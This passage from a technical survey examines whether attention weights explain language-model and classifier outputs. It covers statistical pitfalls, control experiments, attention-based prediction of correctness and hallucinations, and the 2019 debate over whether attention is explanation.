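| 8 | 0.1% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.07 |

Spearman correlation has the same problem. Four values have 24 possible orders, and only a perfect match gives a coefficient above 0.9, so about 14 of 336 unrelated heads would reach that by chance.

If the versions provide only four independent points, chance alone would give about 17 of Qwen2.5-0.5B's heads a correlation above 0.9, 25 above 0.85, 34 above 0.8, and 25 below −0.85. The reported counts are 15, 35, 55 and 24, respectively. Chance could therefore explain the 15 heads above 0.9, but real relationships could produce the same count, and more heads are above 0.8 than chance predicts. With ten independent points, 15 heads above 0.9 would be far too many for chance, so the count is hard to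 interpret without knowing how many independent points the versions provide.

Heads in one model are also not independent. This leaves the expected number of passing heads at 17 but makes the actual number vary more. If 40 heads respond to an edit in the same way, they will tend to pass or fail together, so a large group of passing heads can result from a single coincidence.

The calculation also assumes normally distributed data. Makin and Orban de Xivry show in simulations that a single outlier, or two separate clusters, can produce a sizeable Pearson correlation between unrelated quantities. One version with unusually high mass and unusually high similarity can produce such a correlation for many heads at once.

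### Selection inflates the figure

Suppose a head's true correlation is 0.6. In a small sample it might come out at 0.4 or at 0.92, and only the second would pass the threshold. The heads that pass are therefore disproportionately those whose correlations came out too high by chance, and their average correlation overstates how well they would do on new inputs. In simulations with unrelated quantities, Makin and Orban de Xivry found that the correlations that reached significance were roughly 0.5 to 0.75 in size with 15 points and 0.2 to 0.25 with 100, so a large coefficient can result from the small sample itself.

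Brain imaging researchers have disputed the same mistake. *Personality influences the neural responses to viewing facial expressions of emotion* describes how Vul and colleagues objected to studies that selected the small regions of a brain scan that passed a threshold, then measured an effect in those regions on the same data. Vul and colleagues called the resulting correlations "puzzlingly high".

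*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment on an untrained BERT model with random weights. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and compared many summaries of its internal states with whether each review was positive. Several correlations were nominally significant. According to the paper, a standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove them, but it is harder to deal with an effect that is large relative to chance and no larger than the effect in a random network.

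Changing the words of a document changes both the attention weights and the final vector, even in an untrained transformer. The two can therefore be reliably correlated without the model having learned to use the span.

### Common causes

In the table of versions, head A's attention mass on the span rises with the embedding's similarity to the library query. One explanation is that head A copies the span into the embedding, so more attention to the span makes the embedding more similar to the query. Another is that the edits to the opening sentence raise both numbers. As that sentence changes from being about the pool to being about the library, it gains words about the library, which would raise the similarity even if the model ignored the span. These words also settle what "It" refers to, which could make the span a better match for head A's query vector. In that case, deleting the span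 might leave the similarity almost unchanged.

Similarly, adding text to a prompt takes attention mass away from a span and may also make the right answer less likely for unrelated reasons. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* measured attention heads in a model that searches for the right document within a long prompt. When the number of documents rose from 500 to 10,000, the median mass of six retrieval heads on the right document fell from 0.82 to 0.0018. Six other heads in the same layer acted as attention sinks and gave the right document a mass of 1/N, where N is the number of documents.

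An attention mass of 1/N falls with each added document. If search accuracy also falls each time, the attention mass of these sink heads has a Spearman correlation of exactly 1 with accuracy, although the heads give the right document no special attention. A researcher who varied the number of documents and kept every head with a correlation above 0.9 would select them.

Changing a model's internal states does not always show what causes its output. *Representations in Motion* (2026) patched attention heads and found that the model's answers and a rotation of its internal vectors changed together. Because the experiment did not change the rotation directly, the paper concludes that a common cause probably drives both.

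### Within one prompt and between prompts

The correlation between a head's attention and retrieval similarity or log-probability can differ greatly depending on whether researchers vary the text around one span or compare spans across many documents. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, illustrate this kind of difference with invented data for ten people measured five times each. The two measures have a common within-person correlation of 0.96, but the correlation across the ten people's averages is only 0.13.

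A head's attention mass on a document could closely follow that document's retrieval similarity as a researcher edits it, yet be nearly useless for telling which of ten documents has the highest similarity, because each document has its own baseline of length, wording and competing text. The relationship can even change direction between edits to one document and comparisons across documents, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, argue that the paradox is more common than people think and most likely when someone draws conclusions at one level from data at another.

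Pooling all versions of all documents into one correlation mixes changes within documents with differences between them. Bakdash and Marusich instead fit parallel lines, one for each person, which removes the differences between people's baselines. Fitting one for each document would give each head a single correlation for changes within documents. A separate calculation on the document averages would cover differences between documents.

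The choice of correlation should depend on its intended use. Someone who wants to know what happens when a head's attention to a fixed passage changes needs the correlation within documents. A search engine that ranks passages by attention compares different passages, so even a high correlation across edited versions of one document is the wrong evidence for judging it.

### Embeddings without a summary token

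The procedure suits embedding models that use a summary token. In models that average the final states of all tokens, attention from the last token directly affects only one of the states in the average.

Averaging attention mass over all reading positions still misses part of a span's effect when the model averages its token states to produce its output. In a 100-token document, a 20-token span supplies 20 of the 100 vectors the model averages, even if no token outside the span attends to it. Attention mass leaves out this direct contribution, which can be the larger part of the span's influence. Chen and colleagues say their own approach may work less well for models that average token states.

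### Controls

To avoid selection bias, the researcher chooses heads on one set of document-query pairs and reports their correlations on a **held-out** set. New versions of a document used to choose the heads aren't enough, since they share its wording and query. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), which studies how heads support or suppress an answer, separates these stages, with 192 prompts for finding heads, 200 pairs of prompts for validation and 500 more prompts for the final test.

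*HeadMem* (2026) scored heads by how they attend to answers, then measured their attention mass on the answer in texts it had not used for scoring. Across all heads, the score and the mass had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 in a Llama model, 0.80 in a Mistral model and 0.75 in a Qwen model. This is good evidence that a head's attention to answers carries over to new texts. Whether its correlation with the output also carries over needs a separate test.

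A result can repeat in new data without meaning what it seems to. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), the ranking of 144 heads by the effect of disabling them was nearly identical on new data (correlation 0.974), but the evidence that the top heads served the copying task in particular, rather than the model in general, was weak (p = 0.078). A correlation produced by a common cause will also reappear in new data if the researcher makes the new versions in the same way.

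A **permutation baseline** estimates how many heads would pass by chance. The researcher shuffles the outputs among the versions, recomputes all 336 correlations and counts those above 0.9, then repeats this many times. Each shuffle keeps the heads' masses for each version together, so the baseline accounts for correlations between heads. If the real count is no higher than most of the shuffled counts, it is not evidence that any head's attention is related to the output.

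Shuffling near-copies one by one gives a baseline that is too lenient, because it breaks up the clusters that made high correlations easy to get. The researcher has to move each group of versions as a unit. Four groups have only 24 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.04, before correcting for testing 336 heads. Adding more rewordings within the groups doesn't lower that minimum. Confidence intervals also need to account for the grouping. *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* resamples its 20 prompts as whole units instead of treating each pairing of a head and a prompt as a separate observation.

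*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) uses a different shuffle to test whether a head attends disproportionately to a given stretch of text. It permutes the attention weights within that head, leaving out the first token and the attending token's attention to itself. A head can pass this test in every prompt even if its attention is uncorrelated with the output.

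**Edits that leave the span's wording fixed** remove one common cause. Changing "It reopened in 2018" to "The library reopened in 2018" makes the span itself more similar to the query, whatever the heads do. Keeping the total length constant also prevents dilution. The changed words elsewhere can still affect the output directly, as the opening sentence did. To check for this, a researcher can replace the span with an irrelevant sentence of equal length and make the same edits. If the similarity rises just as much, the rise did not depend on the span.

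**Partial correlations** adjust for causes that the researcher can measure. For mass x, output y and a third quantity z, the formula is

r(xy·z) = [r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)] / √[(1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)]

Let z be the number of words about the library in the opening sentence, and suppose it correlates at 0.95 with both head A's mass and the similarity. Adjusting for z then reduces the correlation between mass and similarity from 0.92 to 0.18, so nearly all of the original correlation is what we would expect if both simply followed the opening sentence. The adjustment accounts only for measured causes. It also leaves little variation when z almost completely determines the mass, as it does here, so a reliable adjusted figure requires many independent versions.

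*Beyond the Opening* (2026) applies this kind of adjustment to the first token of a model's written reasoning. It compares how much attention later positions give that token with how much the predictions at those positions change when the token is replaced with a different one. Position could affect both, so the paper reports the correlations before and after adjusting for it. It also computes them within each piece of reasoning and resamples by question, which keeps differences between questions out of the result.

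A follow-up intervention changes a head's attention directly while the text stays the same, so no edit can act as a common cause. Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) did this in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*. Their models had to translate an English pronoun such as "it" into German, where the right word depends on the gender of an earlier noun. They first correlated each head's attention between the relevant words with whether the model preferred the right translation. Then they set that attention to 0.01 or 0.99 in one head at a time, leaving the other words' pre-softmax scores unchanged.

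In the smaller model, the head with the highest correlation, a little above 0.3, was also the one where changing the attention had the largest effect. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points when the head's attention to the relevant word was set to 0.01, and rose by more than 5 when it was set to 0.99. A correlation threshold of 0.9 would have excluded this head. Mąka and colleagues also found heads with low correlations and large effects, and heads that attended strongly to the relevant words but made no difference when changed. They disregarded losses in accuracy at 0.99, because forcing nearly all of a head's attention onto one word takes it away from others that the model may need.

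Other correlation-based scores for heads have agreed less with the results of interventions. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) scored heads by how well they matched recordings of human brain activity, and separately by their estimated effect under activation patching. The two scores were almost uncorrelated across the heads of each model.

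## Attention to the relevant material and the correctness of answers

A model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, so a head whose attention rises with log-probability may not indicate whether an answer is correct. To test whether attention is related to correctness, researchers run a model on hundreds or thousands of questions, record where it attends and check its answers. These studies do not change the attention, so they can show that it correlates with correctness but not why.

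Many of them report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Attention to the words of a factual question

*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on more than 40,000 prompts. Most prompts asked for a single fact, such as the year a basketball player was born. The researchers measured how much the last position of the prompt drew on the words that determine the answer, in this example the player's name. The name doesn't contain the year, so the model has to recall the year. Earlier research suggested that feed-forward blocks retrieve the fact at the position of the name, and that attention then carries it to the last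 position.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' descriptive measure is the length of the weighted vector A(t, j) f(j), which includes the value vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues had used the same measure on BERT. For a name with several tokens, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the largest length instead of the sum, because a model may attend mostly to one token, such as "Oubre" in "Kelly Oubre Jr." When they sorted the birth-year questions by the measure's total across layers, accuracy rose with the total.

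A logistic regression used attention weights, without the value vectors, to predict whether an answer would be correct. It multiplies each head's weight on the name by a learned coefficient and converts the sum into a probability. The coefficients can be negative, so a good prediction doesn't mean that more attention helps in every head.

A version that used vector lengths instead of attention weights did about equally well. For the 7B model, the two AUROCs were within 0.02 of each other on six of the seven single-fact datasets. One likely reason is that the researchers rescaled each head's figures to the same average and spread, so value vectors make a difference only if their lengths vary within a head.

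The table compares the predictor with the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave to its own answer. All figures are for the 7B model, and the last three columns are AUROCs.

| Question | Correct answers | Attention | Confidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 18% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Football team's founding year | 13% | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
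| Film's director | 58% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Song's performer | 22% | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Person's mother tongue | 48% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Person's citizenship | 63% | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Organisation's headquarters | 61% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

Across the three models and seven datasets, confidence (the answer's probability) had the higher AUROC in 14 of 21 comparisons and attention in six, with one tie. All six wins for attention were on mother tongue or citizenship. Combining the two helped noticeably on headquarters, so attention there contained information that confidence did not. Combining them did not help on films or songs.

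A high AUROC also doesn't make the top-scoring answers reliable. On football teams, 63% of the answers in the predictor's highest-scoring fifth were wrong, compared with 87% of all answers.

### Familiarity as a common cause

Attention to a name could help cause a correct answer by carrying the fact to the last position. Familiarity could also explain both the attention and the correct answer, if a model attends more to names that were common in its training data and knows more facts about those people.

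Invented figures for 200 birth-year questions show how familiarity alone could make attention look useful:

| Players | High attention to the name | Low attention to the name |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | 64 of 80 correct (80%) | 16 of 20 correct (80%) |
| Little known | 4 of 20 correct (20%) | 16 of 80 correct (20%) |
| All | 68 of 100 correct (68%) | 32 of 100 correct (32%) |

Overall, answers are more than twice as accurate when the model's attention to a player's name is high than when it is low. Among equally famous players, attention makes no difference to accuracy, so raising the model's attention to a little-known name would not improve its answers.

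Yuksekgonul and colleagues found strong signs of familiarity in the real data. They measured a player's popularity by the number of site links on the player's page in Wikidata, an online database. Accuracy rose with popularity, and attention weights predicted the popularity of players not used in the fitting, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.65 in each model.

Popularity, as measured by site links, does not account for the whole result. Attention predicted correctness better than popularity did in all 12 comparisons that included both, although the margin was sometimes tiny (0.77 against 0.76 for football teams in the 70B model). But site links are only a rough guide to how often a name appeared in training, so attention may have predicted correctness better because it reflects familiarity more accurately.

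The timing of the signal fits both explanations. In the 7B and 13B models, attention weights from the first half of the layers predicted errors about as well as weights from all layers on most datasets. If a model fails to recall a fact in the early layers, there is little information to move to the last position. If it doesn't recognise a name, the attention weights in those layers may reflect that too.

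### Repeated words in base and instruct models

The relationship between attention and output can also depend on the model's training. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) studied repetition priming, in which having met a word before changes the response to it. They tested seven base models, which learn only to predict text, and eight instruct models, which get further training to follow instructions. The 15 models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

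In one task, the models classified 182 nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with other words in between. The outcome was the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, and priming was the rise in this difference since the noun's first appearance. By the fourth appearance, the difference had risen by 5.04 to 6.89 in the base models. A rise of 5 multiplies the odds of the right label by about 150. In the instruct models, the change ranged from −4.14 to 3.80, so repetition lowered the odds of the right label in some of them. In a second task, which had 21 target words, the models completed sentences.

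Ren and Wang added up the attention from the last token to earlier occurrences of the word, averaged it over the heads in each layer, and divided it by the amount that evenly spread attention would give. In base models, this ratio correlated positively and significantly with priming in both tasks. In instruct models, the correlations were not significant, and all were below 0.12 in absolute value. Most models still gave earlier occurrences more than an even share of attention. Ren and Wang conclude that instruct models also retrieve the earlier word, but that later processing determines what happens to the answer.

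They also removed the ten heads whose attention to earlier occurrences best predicted priming. In the base version of LLaMA3-8B, this reduced priming from 6.89 to 2.62, whereas removing ten random heads reduced it only to 6.12. In the instruct version, priming fell only slightly, from 2.05 to 1.97. The base result supports a causal role for those heads, but the instruct result is harder to interpret, because if attention hardly predicts priming in a model, the ten best predictors may be little better than ten random heads.

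Even in the base models, the benefit depended mostly on the models' earlier answers. When Ren and Wang replaced those answers with dots but kept the repeated nouns, priming fell to about 15% of its former size. The position of a noun's first appearance can't contain the answer that came after it, since positions draw only on earlier text. Attention to the noun may therefore partly be a proxy for attention to the answer beside it.

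Priming is also different from accuracy. In a follow-up test of the LLaMA3 base model on 20 words, the log-probability difference rose from 0.98 to 7.89 over three repetitions. Accuracy was 90% at the start and reached 100% after two repetitions, so the third increased the log-probability difference without improving accuracy.

### Detecting hallucinations from attention

A hallucination is a statement that neither the supplied text nor the facts support. If a model hallucinates because it makes too little use of the supplied text, low attention to that text should help reveal the hallucination. Lookback Lens, a detector from 2024, uses this idea. For every head and every new token, it computes a lookback ratio, which compares attention to the supplied text with attention to what the model has already written. *AggTruth* (2025) uses attention mass more directly. It combines the attention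 that new tokens give to the supplied passage into a few totals and uses them to detect hallucinations.

*Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) compared how well detectors identified hallucinated tokens in text from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It scored them by F1, which is high only if a detector finds most hallucinated tokens and raises few false alarms. Lookback Lens consistently had the lowest scores. A version of it that judged one token at a time had an F1 of 13.2 out of 100 on one task and zero on two others. Hallucinated tokens are rare, and the detector had learned to label nearly every token as not hallucinated.

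The paper's own detector had the highest F1 on summaries and on texts written from data, although it used only attention among output tokens. Attention can therefore help to identify hallucinations without measuring use of the source. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) reports a similar result. In a sample of ten correct and ten incorrect answers, certain heads gave more attention to the preceding token when the answer was correct. The difference was large only for the two preceding tokens, and most heads showed no useful pattern. The preceding token is usually not the evidence for an answer, so this attention more plausibly reflects the model's certainty.

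Sinks make the lookback ratio harder to interpret. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* argues that several attention-based detectors, including Lookback Lens, partly measure sinks. Sinks among the generated tokens tend to accompany hallucinations. A sink in the prompt raises the prompt's share of attention, but the model may not use the rest of the prompt. If the detector counts the start marker as source text, a head that gives the marker 70% of its attention would look well grounded.

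The heads that carry the signal also differ between models. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same hallucinated token, the correlation between heads in matching positions was 0.04. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, since shuffling them leaves the layer's output unchanged, so the low correlation doesn't mean that the models work differently. But a list of useful heads from one model is no help with another.

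Bar-Shalom and colleagues therefore built a detector whose result doesn't depend on the order of the attention heads. In tests with 16 models, it detected hallucinations in models absent from its training data better than the alternatives did. The detector uses token probabilities as well as attention, so the tests don't show how well attention would work alone.

Other detectors use the whole pattern of attention instead of the amount on one passage. One of them, LapEigvals, treats each attention map as a network of connected tokens and summarises its structure. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.889 for LapEigvals on TriviaQA.

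### Attention patterns and correct code

The clearest test of whole attention patterns used code. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) had StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters fill in missing pieces of Java programs. They prepared 10,000 examples for each kind of gap. The model had completed half of these correctly, so guessing whether a completion was correct would be right 50% of the time.

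A separate neural network compressed each head's attention patterns into short vectors, and a clustering program grouped each head's vectors by similarity. A classifier then received only the group labels, one per head, for a total of 720 in the smallest model and 1,920 in the largest. It predicted whether the completion was correct with 55% to 70% accuracy on held-out examples, depending on the kind of gap.

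The classifier did best at predicting whether the model would end a line correctly, with just over 70% accuracy for the largest model. For identifiers, such as variable names, it reached only 55% to 60%. The right identifier can usually be copied from the surrounding code, so attention to relevant material should matter most here. But the classifier had no information about which part of the code contained the answer. Its weak result suggests that the general shape of attention is a limited guide to correctness, but doesn't show how well attention to the right identifier would predict success. The classifier was no more accurate on tasks that the model did well.

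### Looking at the right place and answering wrongly

Images make it easier to mark the relevant material, because researchers can draw a box around it. *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 800 multiple-choice visual puzzles, including paper folding and mental rotation. People averaged about 80%, and the best of 18 models scored below 50%.

For 200 of the puzzles, the researchers measured the share of last-layer attention, averaged over heads, that fell on the correct option while the model wrote out its reasoning. This share had a correlation of 0.34 with correctness, which corresponds to about 12% of the variance. The correlation rose to 0.41 after the researchers adjusted for background areas that collect attention much as sinks do.

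When the model answered correctly, the correct option received 24% of the attention and the wrong options an average of 16%. When it answered incorrectly, the option it chose received 18% and the correct one 17%, a difference well within chance. The second result counts against the explanation that a model attends more to whichever option it is going to choose.

Sinha and colleagues report that accuracy was only 35.7% in the quarter of puzzles with the most attention to the correct option. This is hard to reconcile with their other results. The model answered 87 of the 200 puzzles correctly (43.5%), so the highest-attention quarter would have done worse than average despite the positive correlation. The 35.7% figure affects the exact size of the remaining gap to human accuracy, but not the correlation.

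Attention to the relevant material can be essential to answering correctly even if the two are only modestly correlated. Suppose a model attends to the right region in 90 of 100 questions, answers 54 of those correctly, and gets the other ten wrong. It never succeeds without attending to the right region, yet the correlation between attending and being right is only 0.36. Of its 46 errors, 36 occur when it attends to the right region.

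Real models make many errors of this kind. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a dataset in which people had marked the part of each image that contains the evidence. They compared attention per token inside and outside the marked regions in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. Early layers attended mostly to the text of the question. Deeper layers gave the evidence much more attention than the rest of the image, whether the answer was right or wrong.

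Liu and colleagues suggest that the language part of the model may override the image. In one example, a model answered "nano receiver" for a Logitech product, probably because the two terms often occur together in text. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested this with pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as animals with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the right details but still tended to answer from memory. Separate tests showed that the image-processing part of such models had encoded the unusual details, so the information was probably not missing. For most other errors, attention to the right region does not establish whether the head copied the detail.

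How concentrated a model's attention is predicts correctness even less well than where the attention falls. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) measured how widely attention was spread over the image, and into how many separate patches it fell, in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. On 3,090 questions, the correlations with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001. Neither measure accounts for whether attention fell on the relevant object, so the result is not evidence against using attention to a marked region to predict correctness. Hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention still lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma, so the attended areas did matter.

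PaliGemma made one of its errors after finding the relevant region. The question was whether a dog was wearing a collar, which it was. According to *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), the model's attention was among the most focused 15% and fell on the dog. The score of "Yes" rose through the first ten layers, then dropped sharply at layer 14, and the model answered "No".

If the decisive step comes after attention, the model's later internal states should predict correctness better than attention does. Mann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these states, using questions about whether an object was in the picture. The classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.956 for LLaVA, 0.971 for Qwen2-VL and 0.738 for PaliGemma, while the two measures of focus stayed at about 0.50 in all three models. A more elaborate classifier that used attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA reached 0.725. Attention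 maps contain some information about correctness, but far less than the states produced by attention and feed-forward processing together.

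## Experiments that altered attention in text classifiers

In 2019, three groups of researchers changed attention weights directly while keeping the text the same. Their results started a dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions.

Most of the models in these experiments were small recurrent classifiers, a design older than the transformer. A recurrent network processes a text word by word, updating a running state. The usual type, a bidirectional LSTM, processes the text in both directions and joins the two states at each word, so a word's state can carry information from anywhere in the text. A single attention layer then gives each word one weight, and the output layer classifies the weighted sum of the states. Because the model has no other attention heads or layers, one heatmap (the text with each word shaded by its weight) shows all of its attention.

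### Weak correlations and interchangeable heatmaps

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and shifting attention to other words should change the prediction.

They compared attention with two measures of importance. A word's gradient is how fast the output changes when the word's input changes slightly and the attention weights stay fixed. A word's influence, or leave-one-out effect, is the change in output when the word is removed. For each text, they computed Kendall's τ between the attention weights and each measure. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

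The table shows average τ for seven of their datasets. A range means that the average differed between classes. The averaging model also has an attention layer, but it processes each word separately, so a word's state contains no information from neighbouring words.

| Task | Gradient, recurrent model | Gradient, averaging model | Leave-one-out, recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, good or bad (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
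| Posts on baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Hospital notes, type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Questions on news articles (CNN) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

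Attention was a weak guide to influence in the recurrent models and agreed much better with the gradients in the averaging models. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because the recurrent network mixes information from different words before the attention layer weighs them.

Long texts contain many unimportant words whose ranking is mostly noise, which could lower τ. But the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out effects, and on every dataset except one, those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that attention might still identify the few most important words correctly.

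In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times, keeping the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the prediction. For many texts, the median change was close to zero, even when one word had held most of the attention.

They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged:

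maximise JSD(α′, α) subject to TVD(y′, y) ≤ ε

Here α and y are the original weights and prediction, and α′ and y′ are the new ones. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. The limit ε was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical sets of weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets give weight to none of the same words. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum.

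In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to the word "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. A reader who saw a heatmap of the altered attention would conclude that "was" had led the model to classify the review as negative.

Changing the attention weights can have little effect on a recurrent model's output if the hidden states at most words already encode that the review is negative, because nearly any weighted average of those states gives the same answer. In the formula for deletion, m × (p(S) − p(R)), the two projections are then almost equal, so the mass m hardly matters.

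Notes from patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the attention weights changed those predictions a lot, and the search found few good alternative weights. This is probably because a handful of words identify the condition, and the prediction fails when the model stops attending to them.

### Removing weights until the decision flips

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights identify the states that matter to the output. They ignored how the states had been computed from the words, which made the test easier. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the output layer again. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum of the states would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training, and the model might behave oddly for that reason alone.

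The models sorted questions into ten topics or predicted review ratings. The main design had one attention layer over the words in each sentence and another over the sentences. The experiments altered only the sentence-level layer.

Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. Where it didn't, the two sentences' weights tended to be close. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the two removals often had nearly the same effect, and in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither changed the predicted label. One reason is that several sentences can each be enough to identify the topic, as with the two copies of the library notice.

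Serrano and Smith removed states one after another, in order of estimated importance, until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight, by the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each weight, by the product of the two, and at random.

A hypothetical three-sentence review shows how the rankings can differ. The model classifies the review as positive if the weighted sum of the scores is above zero.

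| Sentence | Attention weight | Score for "positive" | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |

The sum is 0.6, so the label is positive. Ranking by attention removes A first, which raises the rescaled sum to 1.0, and the label changes only after B is also removed. The gradient for each weight is the sentence's score, so ranking by gradient removes B first, and the sum falls to −0.43, which changes the label after one removal. Ranking by the product also removes B first.

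In all 16 of Serrano and Smith's models whose states draw on surrounding words, the gradient ranking beat the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In ten of these models, for more than half of the texts, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking to change the model's decision. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention often did slightly better than ranking by gradient alone. Attention usually beat a random order, and Serrano and Smith conclude that it "noisily predicts" importance.

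Changing the label often required removing a large fraction of the states, whichever ranking was used. This was most striking in recurrent models with one attention layer over hundreds of words, where the decision clearly depended on more than a few highly weighted words. Labels changed after far fewer removals in models whose states drew only on the nearest two words on each side. When the states contained no context, a few removals were enough, and attention did at least as well as gradients. Like the results for the averaging models in the earlier study, this result suggests that attention is most informative when each state represents one word.

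Counting label changes suits tasks with five or ten possible answers. Serrano and Smith note that it would be too crude for a language model, where almost any disturbance might change the next word. They also did not test models with multiple attention heads.

### Retraining the model instead of editing its weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but rejected their conclusions from altered attention. A trained model computes its attention weights with a layer it learned together with its other parts. Jain and Wallace had set the weights directly, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only one probability to preserve, and finding alternative weights is unsurprising. The same freedom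 makes weights unidentifiable in long texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four other tests.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the model with equal attention weights on all words to test whether it needed attention. The F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They excluded both datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". F1 fell more on IMDB (0.902 to 0.879), anaemia (0.938 to 0.899) and diabetes (0.775 to 0.706).

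This is a good reason to disregard 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace found some of their lowest correlations. But it doesn't explain why attention's correlation with leave-one-out effects was only 0.30 to 0.44 on the three datasets where attention helped most.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of the model from different random seeds to see how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. On short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the copies had similar attention weights, so very different weights there would be unusual. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between copies, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable. This variation is also a problem for anyone using an attention heatmap as an explanation, since retraining the same model could produce a different heatmap.

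**A trained adversary.** To find out whether a complete model could learn misleading attention, they trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

TVD(y′, y) − λ KL(α′ ‖ α)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is another measure of how much two sets of weights differ, and a larger λ rewards the model more for moving its attention. On IMDB, the adversary reached a JSD of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 of 0.905, so it lost no accuracy. On diabetes, it reached 0.409 without loss, but at 0.646 its F1 had dropped to 0.690.

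Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore confirmed, by their own stricter standard, that a model can make almost the same predictions with very different attention. They also showed that adjusting weights separately for each text makes this look easier than it is, because a model trained to shift its attention by the same amount agreed less with the original predictions.

Finally, they gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark useful words, they should improve the network's performance. The table shows its F1 scores.

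| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights were more useful than those the simple network learned itself. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. They worked well on the anaemia data, but there they had also stayed closer to the original weights. The original model's attention was clearly not arbitrary, and the alternatives were mostly worse at marking informative words.

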